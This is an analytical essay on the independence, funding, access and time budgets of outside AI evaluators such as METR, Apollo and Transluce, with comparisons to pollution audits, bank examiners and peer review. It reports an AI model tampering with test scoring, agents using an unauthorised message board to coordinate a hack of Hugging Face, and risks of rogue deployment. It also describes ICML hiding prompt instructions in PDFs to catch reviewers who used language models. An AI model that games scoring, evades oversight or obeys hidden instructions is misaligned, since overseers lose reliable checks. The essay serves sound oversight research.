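Every plant in the new arrangement got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy started a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it helped by itself, but they did not test this by randomly assigning the pay to some auditors and not others.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. The higher fee is unlikely to explain the result by itself. Doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the fee rose by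 an average of 21,000, so many auditors would have earned more by keeping the money and inventing the numbers as before.

Copying only one part of the Gujarat package may therefore achieve very little for AI, and not all of the package could be copied. A second team can measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney a week later and expect a similar number, but evaluators have no equally settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

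### Factories and emissions tests

A large observational study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, separates some of the pressures that the Gujarat experiment changed together. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits that checked factories supplying international companies for violations of labour standards, such as child labour or unsafe buildings. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had been to the factory before, which fits the idea that familiarity makes auditors more lenient. Teams with less training or experience reported fewer too, so incentives were not the only thing that mattered.

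Nobody assigned these factories to different payers at random, so factories that commission their own audits may be better run, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this. The result is still in the same direction as that of the Gujarat experiment, where such differences cannot explain the effect.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and three colleagues used 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 garages and other facilities in New York State to study the effects of competition. The law capped the price of a test, so garages could not compete much on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Garages with more rivals nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers also found signs that new garages used leniency to break into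 the market.

Many people want more AI evaluators, because the existing ones cannot cover all the important models and risks. The emissions study gives a reason to be careful about how the market grows. If developers keep choosing their own evaluators, each new evaluator gives them another alternative to one who has been difficult.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

In the main arrangements of 2026, the developer has chosen the evaluator. The funding comes from more varied sources, and the amount is a poor guide to how dependent the evaluator is.

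METR has the strictest funding rule. It is funded mainly by donations, but does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. Developers also give METR free use of their AI models. When METR is testing those models, this is an expense of the evaluation. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, where free use is closer to a subsidy that the developer could withdraw.

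Apollo Research has had several sources of income. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. The British government later contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception, and Apollo also advised a developer on part of its safety policy. At the end of 2024, according to Apollo's *18 Month Update* (2024), it was still looking for large recurring commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising. OpenAI chose Apollo for a four-month embedded evaluation by a team of six. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as building on earlier joint work, so the two organisations were research partners before Apollo started assessing OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying for the pilot.

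Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is more explicit about its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff for the six-week pilot, but covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the embedded team. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees, which METR refuses. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, but relying on Anthropic employees for about a third of its revenue could still make it awkward for Transluce to publish a report that damages Anthropic or flatters a rival.

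Of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is the hardest to regard as an outside check. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, which led Mowshowitz to compare its role to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the approach would also have shown Goodfire what a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors.

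Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It is unclear who pays for SecureBio's work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic said at the same time that pooled or government funding would be better. No such fund existed. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

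#### What counts as independent

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise and independence. It says an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on that company financially or operationally.

Accenture arguably meets the financial part of this test more easily than a small nonprofit would. Even $1 billion from Anthropic over five years would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which was roughly $70 billion in 2025. But the evaluators work for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, for which Anthropic could be a very important client. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses, and would be embarrassed to find that a product it uses and recommends is unsafe.

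The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published a stricter standard on the same day as the Accenture deal. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that developers neither own nor govern their embedded evaluators, that the two do no other significant business with each other, and that no payment depend on what the evaluator finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

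Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' ties to industry, describes gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. Under AEF-1, evaluators report whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left such a job or are about to take one. In METR's November 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure, but the AEF-1 question would not have revealed them. Many scientific journals count competing interests from several years back. For *PNAS*, the period is the 48 months before submission.

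### The dispute over METR

The sharpest criticism of these arrangements concerns METR, because it has worked with the leading developers for longer than most and many people regard it as the best evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators such as METR in every leading AI company. A few days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in response that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

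Much of the evidence about personal ties comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to exclude people with comparable relationships from an audit. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People have also moved directly between AI companies and evaluators, including an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

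Gyges's argument about money is weaker. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, a foundation two steps away has much less influence over a report than a client who pays for it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a better argument from similar facts. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three, so outsiders may reasonably distrust the result whatever anyone's intentions. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the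 assessment materially less.

Curi also reports the usual reply, that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models. This is true, and a rule against evaluators with a friend or former colleague at Anthropic would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. That is a reason not to exclude them all, but it doesn't show that the ties are harmless.

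METR's published work is a better defence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. An evaluator that only wanted to please its client would not have published that. Anthropic responded in October by giving METR more access, so the adverse report did not lose METR the client, and p in the earlier formula has been low so far. The criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate, though, because the model was already in public use and METR was objecting to an argument, not asking Anthropic to withdraw a product. Nobody has seen how either side would behave if a finding put a major release at risk.

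Gyges cites about 35 employees at METR and doubts that more than a handful work directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, which is more than Gyges suggests but still very few compared with the thousands at Anthropic.

Gyges is right about authority. No law obliges Anthropic to let METR in, and METR's staff know it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that METR had not intended to claim that it provided meaningful oversight, and that its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. METR has since become much more experienced and gained much better access, but it still depends on the developer's permission. It has no fee to lose, so its equivalent of V is future access, and refusing the developer's money does not protect that access.

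### Examiners stationed inside banks

Amodei's essay cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators permanently assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, where they attend meetings, read internal documents and question managers. Gyges objected that bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority. The comparison is still useful, because problems that bank examiners face despite that authority are likely to be worse for AI evaluators who lack it.

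The main worry is capture, in which examiners come to share the outlook of the bank they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and an organisation that valued consensus so highly that staff hesitated to raise concerns. The New York Fed then hired specialists who were supposed to be more assertive. One of them, Carmen Segarra, was assigned to Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. ProPublica reported in *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) that she secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues and superiors pressed her to soften that view. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her findings were the reason.

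Such stories show how capture might happen, but not how common it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compares how state and federal examiners rated the same banks in the United States, where many state-chartered banks are examined by each in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, the difference can't be explained by federal examiners seeing worse banks. The reason state examiners were more lenient is less certain. They may have been closer to the banks, more concerned about the local economy or less well resourced.

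Distance between examiners and the firms they supervise also has drawbacks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after a federal regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar local banks with other supervisors. Nearby examiners had apparently been restraining these banks, even if some had become friendly with the bankers.

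Bank regulators try to let examiners work closely with a bank without being captured by it. Lead examiners generally rotate off a large bank after about five years, and senior examiners must usually wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Rotation can destroy the knowledge that made an examiner useful. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by a unit that was supposed to manage the bank's own risks. A 2014 review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had recommended examining the unit years earlier. The examination never took place, partly because few people on the team knew much about the unit after a reorganisation in 2011. An AI evaluator would face the same problem more quickly, since a developer's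 models and internal systems change within months. Replacing a few team members at a time, with some overlap, preserves more knowledge than replacing the whole team at once. Rotation is also not enough on its own, since 29% of audits in Gujarat were false despite a three-year limit on audit firms.

Much as companies choose their auditors, American banks can choose their regulator by changing the kind of charter they hold, and several regulators depend on fees from the banks they supervise. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. Government evaluators of AI would be open to similar pressure if developers could choose between them, within one country or across borders.

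### Choosing when few evaluators are competent

Evidence from other industries favours having someone other than the audited party choose and pay the evaluator. This is hard in AI because only a handful of organisations can do some of the work and most evaluators specialise. Choosing evaluators at random would be fair, but it wouldn't help if biologists were assigned to test for scheming.

Letting the developer choose its evaluator is practical because the developer knows what expertise it needs, can check that outsiders will keep its secrets, and can start immediately. A developer that wants a real check can also give up some of its power in advance by signing for several years, fixing the fee and the access at the start, and waiving the right to end the agreement because of a finding. Credit rating agencies agreed to something similar with New York's attorney general in 2008, when they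 began to require payment for their ratings up front. An issuer that has already paid cannot make the fee depend on a good rating, although it can still use another agency next time.

A pooled fund would go further. Developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent board would hire the evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, works roughly like this, with compulsory fees from those companies. A fund would help organisations such as Apollo, whose leaders have spent much time looking for donors, and would make evaluators less reliant on charities whose money comes from investors in AI. It would help METR less, because METR already refuses developers' money but still needs their permission to evaluate their models. Evaluators would remain dependent on developers in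 the most important way if developers still decided whom to admit.

Random assignment deals directly with that dependence, provided that developers must accept whoever the draw selects. Even with only two qualified evaluators for a given risk, a developer could no longer reward the more agreeable one with its next contract. Random assignment was easier in the Gujarat experiment, which had 42 audit firms in its first year, a standard list of pollutants and short visits. An AI evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, so drawing once every year or two would make more sense than drawing for every model. Developers would still need the right to reject individuals for security reasons, as OpenAI can for Transluce's team. Someone outside the company should review those rejections, because developers could otherwise use them to avoid demanding evaluators. Random assignment would do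 little about friendships in a field this small, which disclosure and recusal handle better.

Government evaluators can have a legal right to enter and stay, which none of the private evaluators has. Britain and the United States already have capable teams, but developers have mostly given them access voluntarily. Governments tend to pay less than AI companies, which makes it hard to keep specialists, and political leaders may have reasons to favour a domestic company or avoid bad news. In September 2026, the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself, according to Curi.

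A government can choose and pay evaluators without employing them. The British government has already contracted Apollo to develop tests and given money to METR. If a public body paid such organisations and assigned them to developers, and the law required developers to admit them, it could draw on the few competent people without making their next job depend on pleasing a developer. This seems the most promising arrangement while evaluators are scarce. It needs legislation, and the public body would need enough expertise to recognise poor work. In Gujarat, recognising poor work required measuring the same chimney a second time.

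## Time, workload and effort

An independent, competent evaluator can still miss a serious flaw for lack of time. Overworked reviewers rarely say that they skipped something. They submit a report of the usual length with a verdict, and readers often can't tell how much work went into it.

### Too many papers for the reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for AI research, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. In 2026 it had 17,886 reviewers. Above them were 1,728 area chairs, who managed the reviews, and 251 senior area chairs, who had nearly 100 papers each. ICML required qualified authors to review other people's papers if they wanted their own considered, so some reviewers had not volunteered.

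Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that this pressure leaves less attention for each paper and encourages senior area chairs to rely on numerical scores. He also thinks people forced to review will do the minimum needed to protect their own submissions. He bases these claims on experience rather than measurement, but ICML 2026 produced some evidence about how busy reviewers behave.

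The conference banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In 2026 it kept the ban under a conservative policy and added a permissive policy that let reviewers use a language model to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers chose the policy at random for a subset of papers and reviewers.

The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because of their length.

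Language models may still affect reviewers' judgement. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the two groups differed less in practice than intended. Nobody planted errors in the submissions, so the experiment could not measure whether one group missed more of them.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 reviewers and chairs afterwards. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it prohibited. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. The real figures may be higher. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a language model polished, but the ban covered polishing too.

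#### Catching reviewers with hidden text

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a blog post by ICML's chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes how the conference also tried to detect reviews copied from language models. For each paper, the chairs drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. If a review contained both phrases, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a language model and copied its output. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

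The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

A positive result from this check is very strong evidence. The chairs put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. A negative result is much weaker evidence because reviewers could defeat the check by rewriting the text or removing the hidden instruction, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. Even in trials, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, a total that includes reviews by people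 who were allowed some use of language models. Comparing that 1% with the survey's 22.5% would therefore exaggerate how much the check missed, but it clearly missed a lot.

The check also has little to do with effort. A reviewer who studied a paper for two days and then had a language model write up the notes could lose their own paper, while one who skimmed it for ten minutes and typed a few generic complaints was safe. The chairs said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. Effort is hard to observe, so organisations tend to check for whatever leaves a record. A developer or regulator could make the same mistake with an AI evaluator by confirming that it ran every listed test without asking whether anyone thought hard about the results.

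### What money and deadlines buy

From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 for a completed review and offering them nothing. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49.8% of the 414 paid invitations led to a review, compared with 42.2% of the 301 unpaid ones. Paid reviews also arrived after 11 days instead of 12.

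The quality of the reviews did not change. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, editors gave both groups a median score of 75 out of 100. The measure was fairly crude, since editors scored only 62% of the reports and did not count errors, but it gives no reason to think that $250 made anyone read more carefully.

Each extra review would also cost the journal about $1,600. For every 100 invitations, it would pay roughly $12,400 for about 50 reviews and get 7.6 more than it would have had without paying. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

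In a larger experiment, reported in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups to compare cash with other ways of speeding up reviews. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median review time by 12 days without any payment. Adding a $100 reward for meeting the shorter deadline cut it by another 8 days. Telling referees that the journal would publish their turnaround times had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of these changes had much effect on the quality of the reports.

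In a pilot that began in 2024, the journal *Biology Open* put reviewers on contract and paid them £220 per review. Papers in the pilot received a first decision in under five working days on average, compared with more than a month for the journal's other papers. The journal was satisfied with the quality, but it did not assign papers to the two systems at random.

In all three cases the journal rewarded reviewers for finishing, or for finishing quickly, and they did. The Gujarat regulator's auditors, by contrast, earned more if their readings were accurate. An AI evaluator needs enough money to do the work, but a larger fee for delivering a report by the launch date is likely to make the report punctual. Shorter deadlines did not make the economists' reports worse, which is somewhat reassuring. But a referee's review takes only hours, so most of a six-week deadline is waiting time, while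 a two-week deadline for testing an AI model cuts into the time needed for the tests.

### Changes that help reviewers find more

Neither money nor training has reliably improved journal reviews, but editors have tried other methods. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the meta-analysis cited earlier for its results on training, covers 22 randomised trials in biomedical journals.

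| Change | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | 2 | Better final papers (0.58 standard deviations) |
| Giving reviewers a reporting checklist | 2 | No improvement in final papers |
| Revealing reviewers' names | 7 | Slightly better reports (0.14 standard deviations), fewer recommendations to reject |
| Hiding authors' names | 6 | No effect on reports or rejections |

Adding a statistician helped the most, with an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations, which would move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. But both trials took place at one Spanish journal, *Medicina Clínica*, and together analysed only about a hundred papers. They also scored how clearly and fully each paper reported the research, not whether the research was sound. The result still fits the calculation for panels of reviewers, in which someone who can see different errors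 adds more than another generalist.

Reviewers who knew their names would be revealed wrote slightly better reports, but their odds of recommending rejection were 0.56 times those of anonymous reviewers. If half of the anonymous reviewers would have rejected a paper, only about 36% of the named ones would. This may mean that anonymous reviewers are too harsh, or that named reviewers are reluctant to make enemies. AI evaluators are nearly always known to the developer, and they need its cooperation for future evaluations. Their reports may therefore be careful and detailed but reach verdicts that are too gentle, so readers have reason to check whether the verdict follows from the details.

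#### Juniors with a good checklist

The disappointing result for checklists seems to conflict with a later study, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019). It involved 119 students and young researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed a short online course and then had up to 30 minutes to examine one real manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. The tool listed specific pieces of information for eight important topics, such as how patients were randomised, and participants checked whether the manuscript included each one. They also had to compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance, since trial authors sometimes switch to an outcome that looks better.

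Chauvin and colleagues compared the juniors' answers with the journal reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers decided which topics the manuscripts' authors had actually reported incompletely.

| | Juniors with COBPeer | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported topics detected | 86% | 20% |
| False alarms on adequately reported topics | 39% | 23% |
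| Switched main outcomes detected | 61% | 11% |
| False alarms on unswitched outcomes | 23% | 2% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the journals' reviewers. They had to judge the whole paper, weren't asked to check these topics one by one, and may have noticed gaps they didn't mention. Still, they complained about 20% of the topics with missing information and 23% of the topics without it, so an editor who used their complaints to find the gaps would have done no better than by picking topics at random. The juniors' complaints were more useful despite the higher false alarm rate, because the juniors were about 2.2 times as likely to complain about a topic with missing information as about one without.

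COBPeer and the failed checklists are easier to reconcile because the studies measured different things. Chauvin and colleagues counted the gaps that people found, while the earlier trials measured the final papers, which also depended on whether authors fixed the problems reviewers pointed out. COBPeer's questions were also more specific, and the juniors had no other task. A checklist can greatly improve detection of the problems it lists but still change little if nobody acts on the answers.

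For an AI evaluation, this suggests giving a junior person or an AI system precise questions for the routine checks, such as whether the developer tested the final checkpoint, how many attempts the model got at each task, and whether the developer left out any test it had said it would run. Someone more senior can then discard the false alarms and spend the rest of their time on the developer's argument, which no checklist covers.

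### Rare flaws and tired inspectors

Some mistakes come from the way attention works, and even a well-paid specialist would make them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. After many pictures without a tool, people stop searching sooner, often before they would have found one.

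Some of those misses probably happened because people pressed the wrong button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect mostly disappeared in a simpler task when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe and his colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

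Fatigue also affects how many problems inspectors report. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections in three American states. Inspectors cited nearly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They cited a further 5% or so fewer when the visit was likely to make them finish later than usual. Kitchens inspected later in the day are unlikely to be cleaner, so inspectors presumably missed some violations. Inspectors also cited more violations when the place they had visited just before had many.

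AI evaluators do a lot of this kind of work. After a test, someone has to read transcripts of what the model did, and nearly all of them show nothing wrong. Nobody has measured how often evaluators miss the exceptions, and reading text is different from scanning pictures. But evaluators are probably prone to the same errors, especially just before a report is due.

### How long AI evaluators get

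When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time with only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The work spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and METR tested earlier checkpoints of the model, not the final one.

Access has improved since then. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning. Evaluation time has not increased much, at least in the cases where METR has disclosed it. METR had ten business days, or two weeks, for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about the same as for o3.

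Meanwhile, the work has become harder. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, and its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than seven times as long. Longer tasks take more effort to design, and METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them to learn how long they take. The transcripts are also longer, and someone has to check them for cheating before the score can be trusted. METR found that o3 had tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts, but in one task, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

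Under the AI Security Institute's timetable, described earlier, ten business days is enough to run the automated tests and perhaps start the manual work that follows if the results raise concerns.

#### Longer visits by small teams

Evaluators have spent longer on questions not tied to the release of one model. METR's *Updates* list two three-week tests of the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and some fifteen interviews.

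METR's shortest recent visit concerned the most alarming event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

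| METR's work in 2026 | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days | Up to 3.6 |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| AI-driven research at Anthropic | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 28 |

The person-week totals come from simple multiplication and leave out work done elsewhere, such as writing. Even the largest is only a little over half a year's work for one person. The estimate from that work was also quite uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier real work. More time might have narrowed the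 range, though some of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks.

In six days at OpenAI, the investigators had time only to concentrate on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first sets of data turned out to be inadequate. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the investigation would have been much weaker if the company had refused to allow more time.

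In October 2026, METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 in model credits over the six days, and that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost $10 million or more. Computing was the main expense, since the salaries of three people for six days are a small fraction of $400,000. Investigators of an incident like this have to rerun the agents many times under slightly different conditions to learn what caused the behaviour, and each run makes heavy use of a very expensive model.

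METR could not pay for many such investigations from donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would cover only seven at $10 million each. A developer can supply its own model for less than it charges customers, so it makes sense for the developer to provide the credits. But then the developer controls how much investigation takes place, unless the two sides have agreed on the amount beforehand.

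Staff may be scarcer than money. METR, whose 27 technical staff also do research and build new tests, published five assessments of Anthropic or OpenAI between 22 September and 5 November 2026. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for. An evaluator that never turns down a request will eventually be overloaded and have to do each evaluation less thoroughly, much as ICML's reviewers did.

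### What a time and budget clause should contain

A contractual right to "adequate time" gives an evaluator little protection, because the developer will probably decide what is adequate a week before launch. The parties can do better by agreeing on the flaw they want to be able to find and basing the evaluator's time on how long it would take to find it.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of attempts at a certain kind of task. The chance that it never does so in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the evaluator needs

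n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An evaluator needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p per attempt. That is about 300 attempts for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 for one that occurs once in 1,000. If the person reading the transcripts notices the behaviour with probability r, the requirement rises to about 3/(p × r).

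In an invented example, the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 attempts and the reader misses 30% of the cases, as Wolfe's volunteers did with rare targets, so r is 0.7. The evaluator then needs about 4,300 attempts. At $50 each, the computing costs $215,000. At five minutes per transcript, the reading takes about 358 hours, or nine person-weeks. To finish in ten business days, four or five people would have to read full-time.

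Evaluators use AI systems to pick out suspicious transcripts, which saves most of the reading time but adds those systems' blind spots. The calculation of how many attempts are needed to detect rare behaviour also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it doesn't, running more attempts won't help. The calculation can still expose an impossible plan. If the budget covers 200 attempts and two people for a week, the evaluator can't say much about behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts, and both the evaluator and the developer should know that before they start.

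The AI Security Institute's timings suggest allowing at least four weeks to evaluate a major new model whose developer claims that severe risks are low, with several more weeks available if early results are worrying. A minor update may need only a few days of automated tests. Four weeks is a significant delay for a developer whose rivals release new models every few months. The evaluator can shorten it by preparing its tests on earlier checkpoints and repeating the important ones on the final version, as long as the contract reserves time for the repeats.

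The clause itself could be fairly short:

- The period starts when the evaluator has working access to the final checkpoint and the agreed documents. If access fails or the developer takes a week to answer a question, the deadline moves by the same amount.
- The evaluator commits a minimum number of person-weeks and names the people who will do the work, including how much of their time is already promised to other projects.
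- The developer provides enough credits for an agreed number of attempts, with speed limits that let the evaluator use them in the time available. It can't reduce them because of what the evaluator finds. Any fee is also fixed in advance.
- If certain warning signs appear, the evaluator can extend the work by a set number of weeks, with more credits, without asking permission. The parties list the signs beforehand. Deliberate concealment by the model would be one, and test data too incomplete to answer the question would be another.
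- Testing stops several days before the report is due, so that the evaluator can reread doubtful transcripts and write up the results without also running new experiments.
- The published report gives the number of working days, people and attempts, how many transcripts a person actually read, and which planned tests the evaluator dropped.

The last item takes almost no effort, and evaluators could adopt it without waiting for a developer to agree to the others. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR is frank about the weakness of its measurements but does not state how many people did the work or how long they had. Jurkovic and colleagues at least warned readers that their review of Anthropic's risk report was lightweight. If evaluators also reported their hours and the number of transcripts, readers could estimate how rare a flaw the evaluators had any chance of finding.

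## What the evaluator can see, and when

Extra time helps evaluators only if they look where the flaw can appear. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 arose during development, and Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only a final checkpoint, shortly before its public release.

### Problems that a finished model doesn't show

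Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could cause harm during internal use, before its release. For example, it could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. An evaluator who receives the model a week before launch is too late to prevent either.

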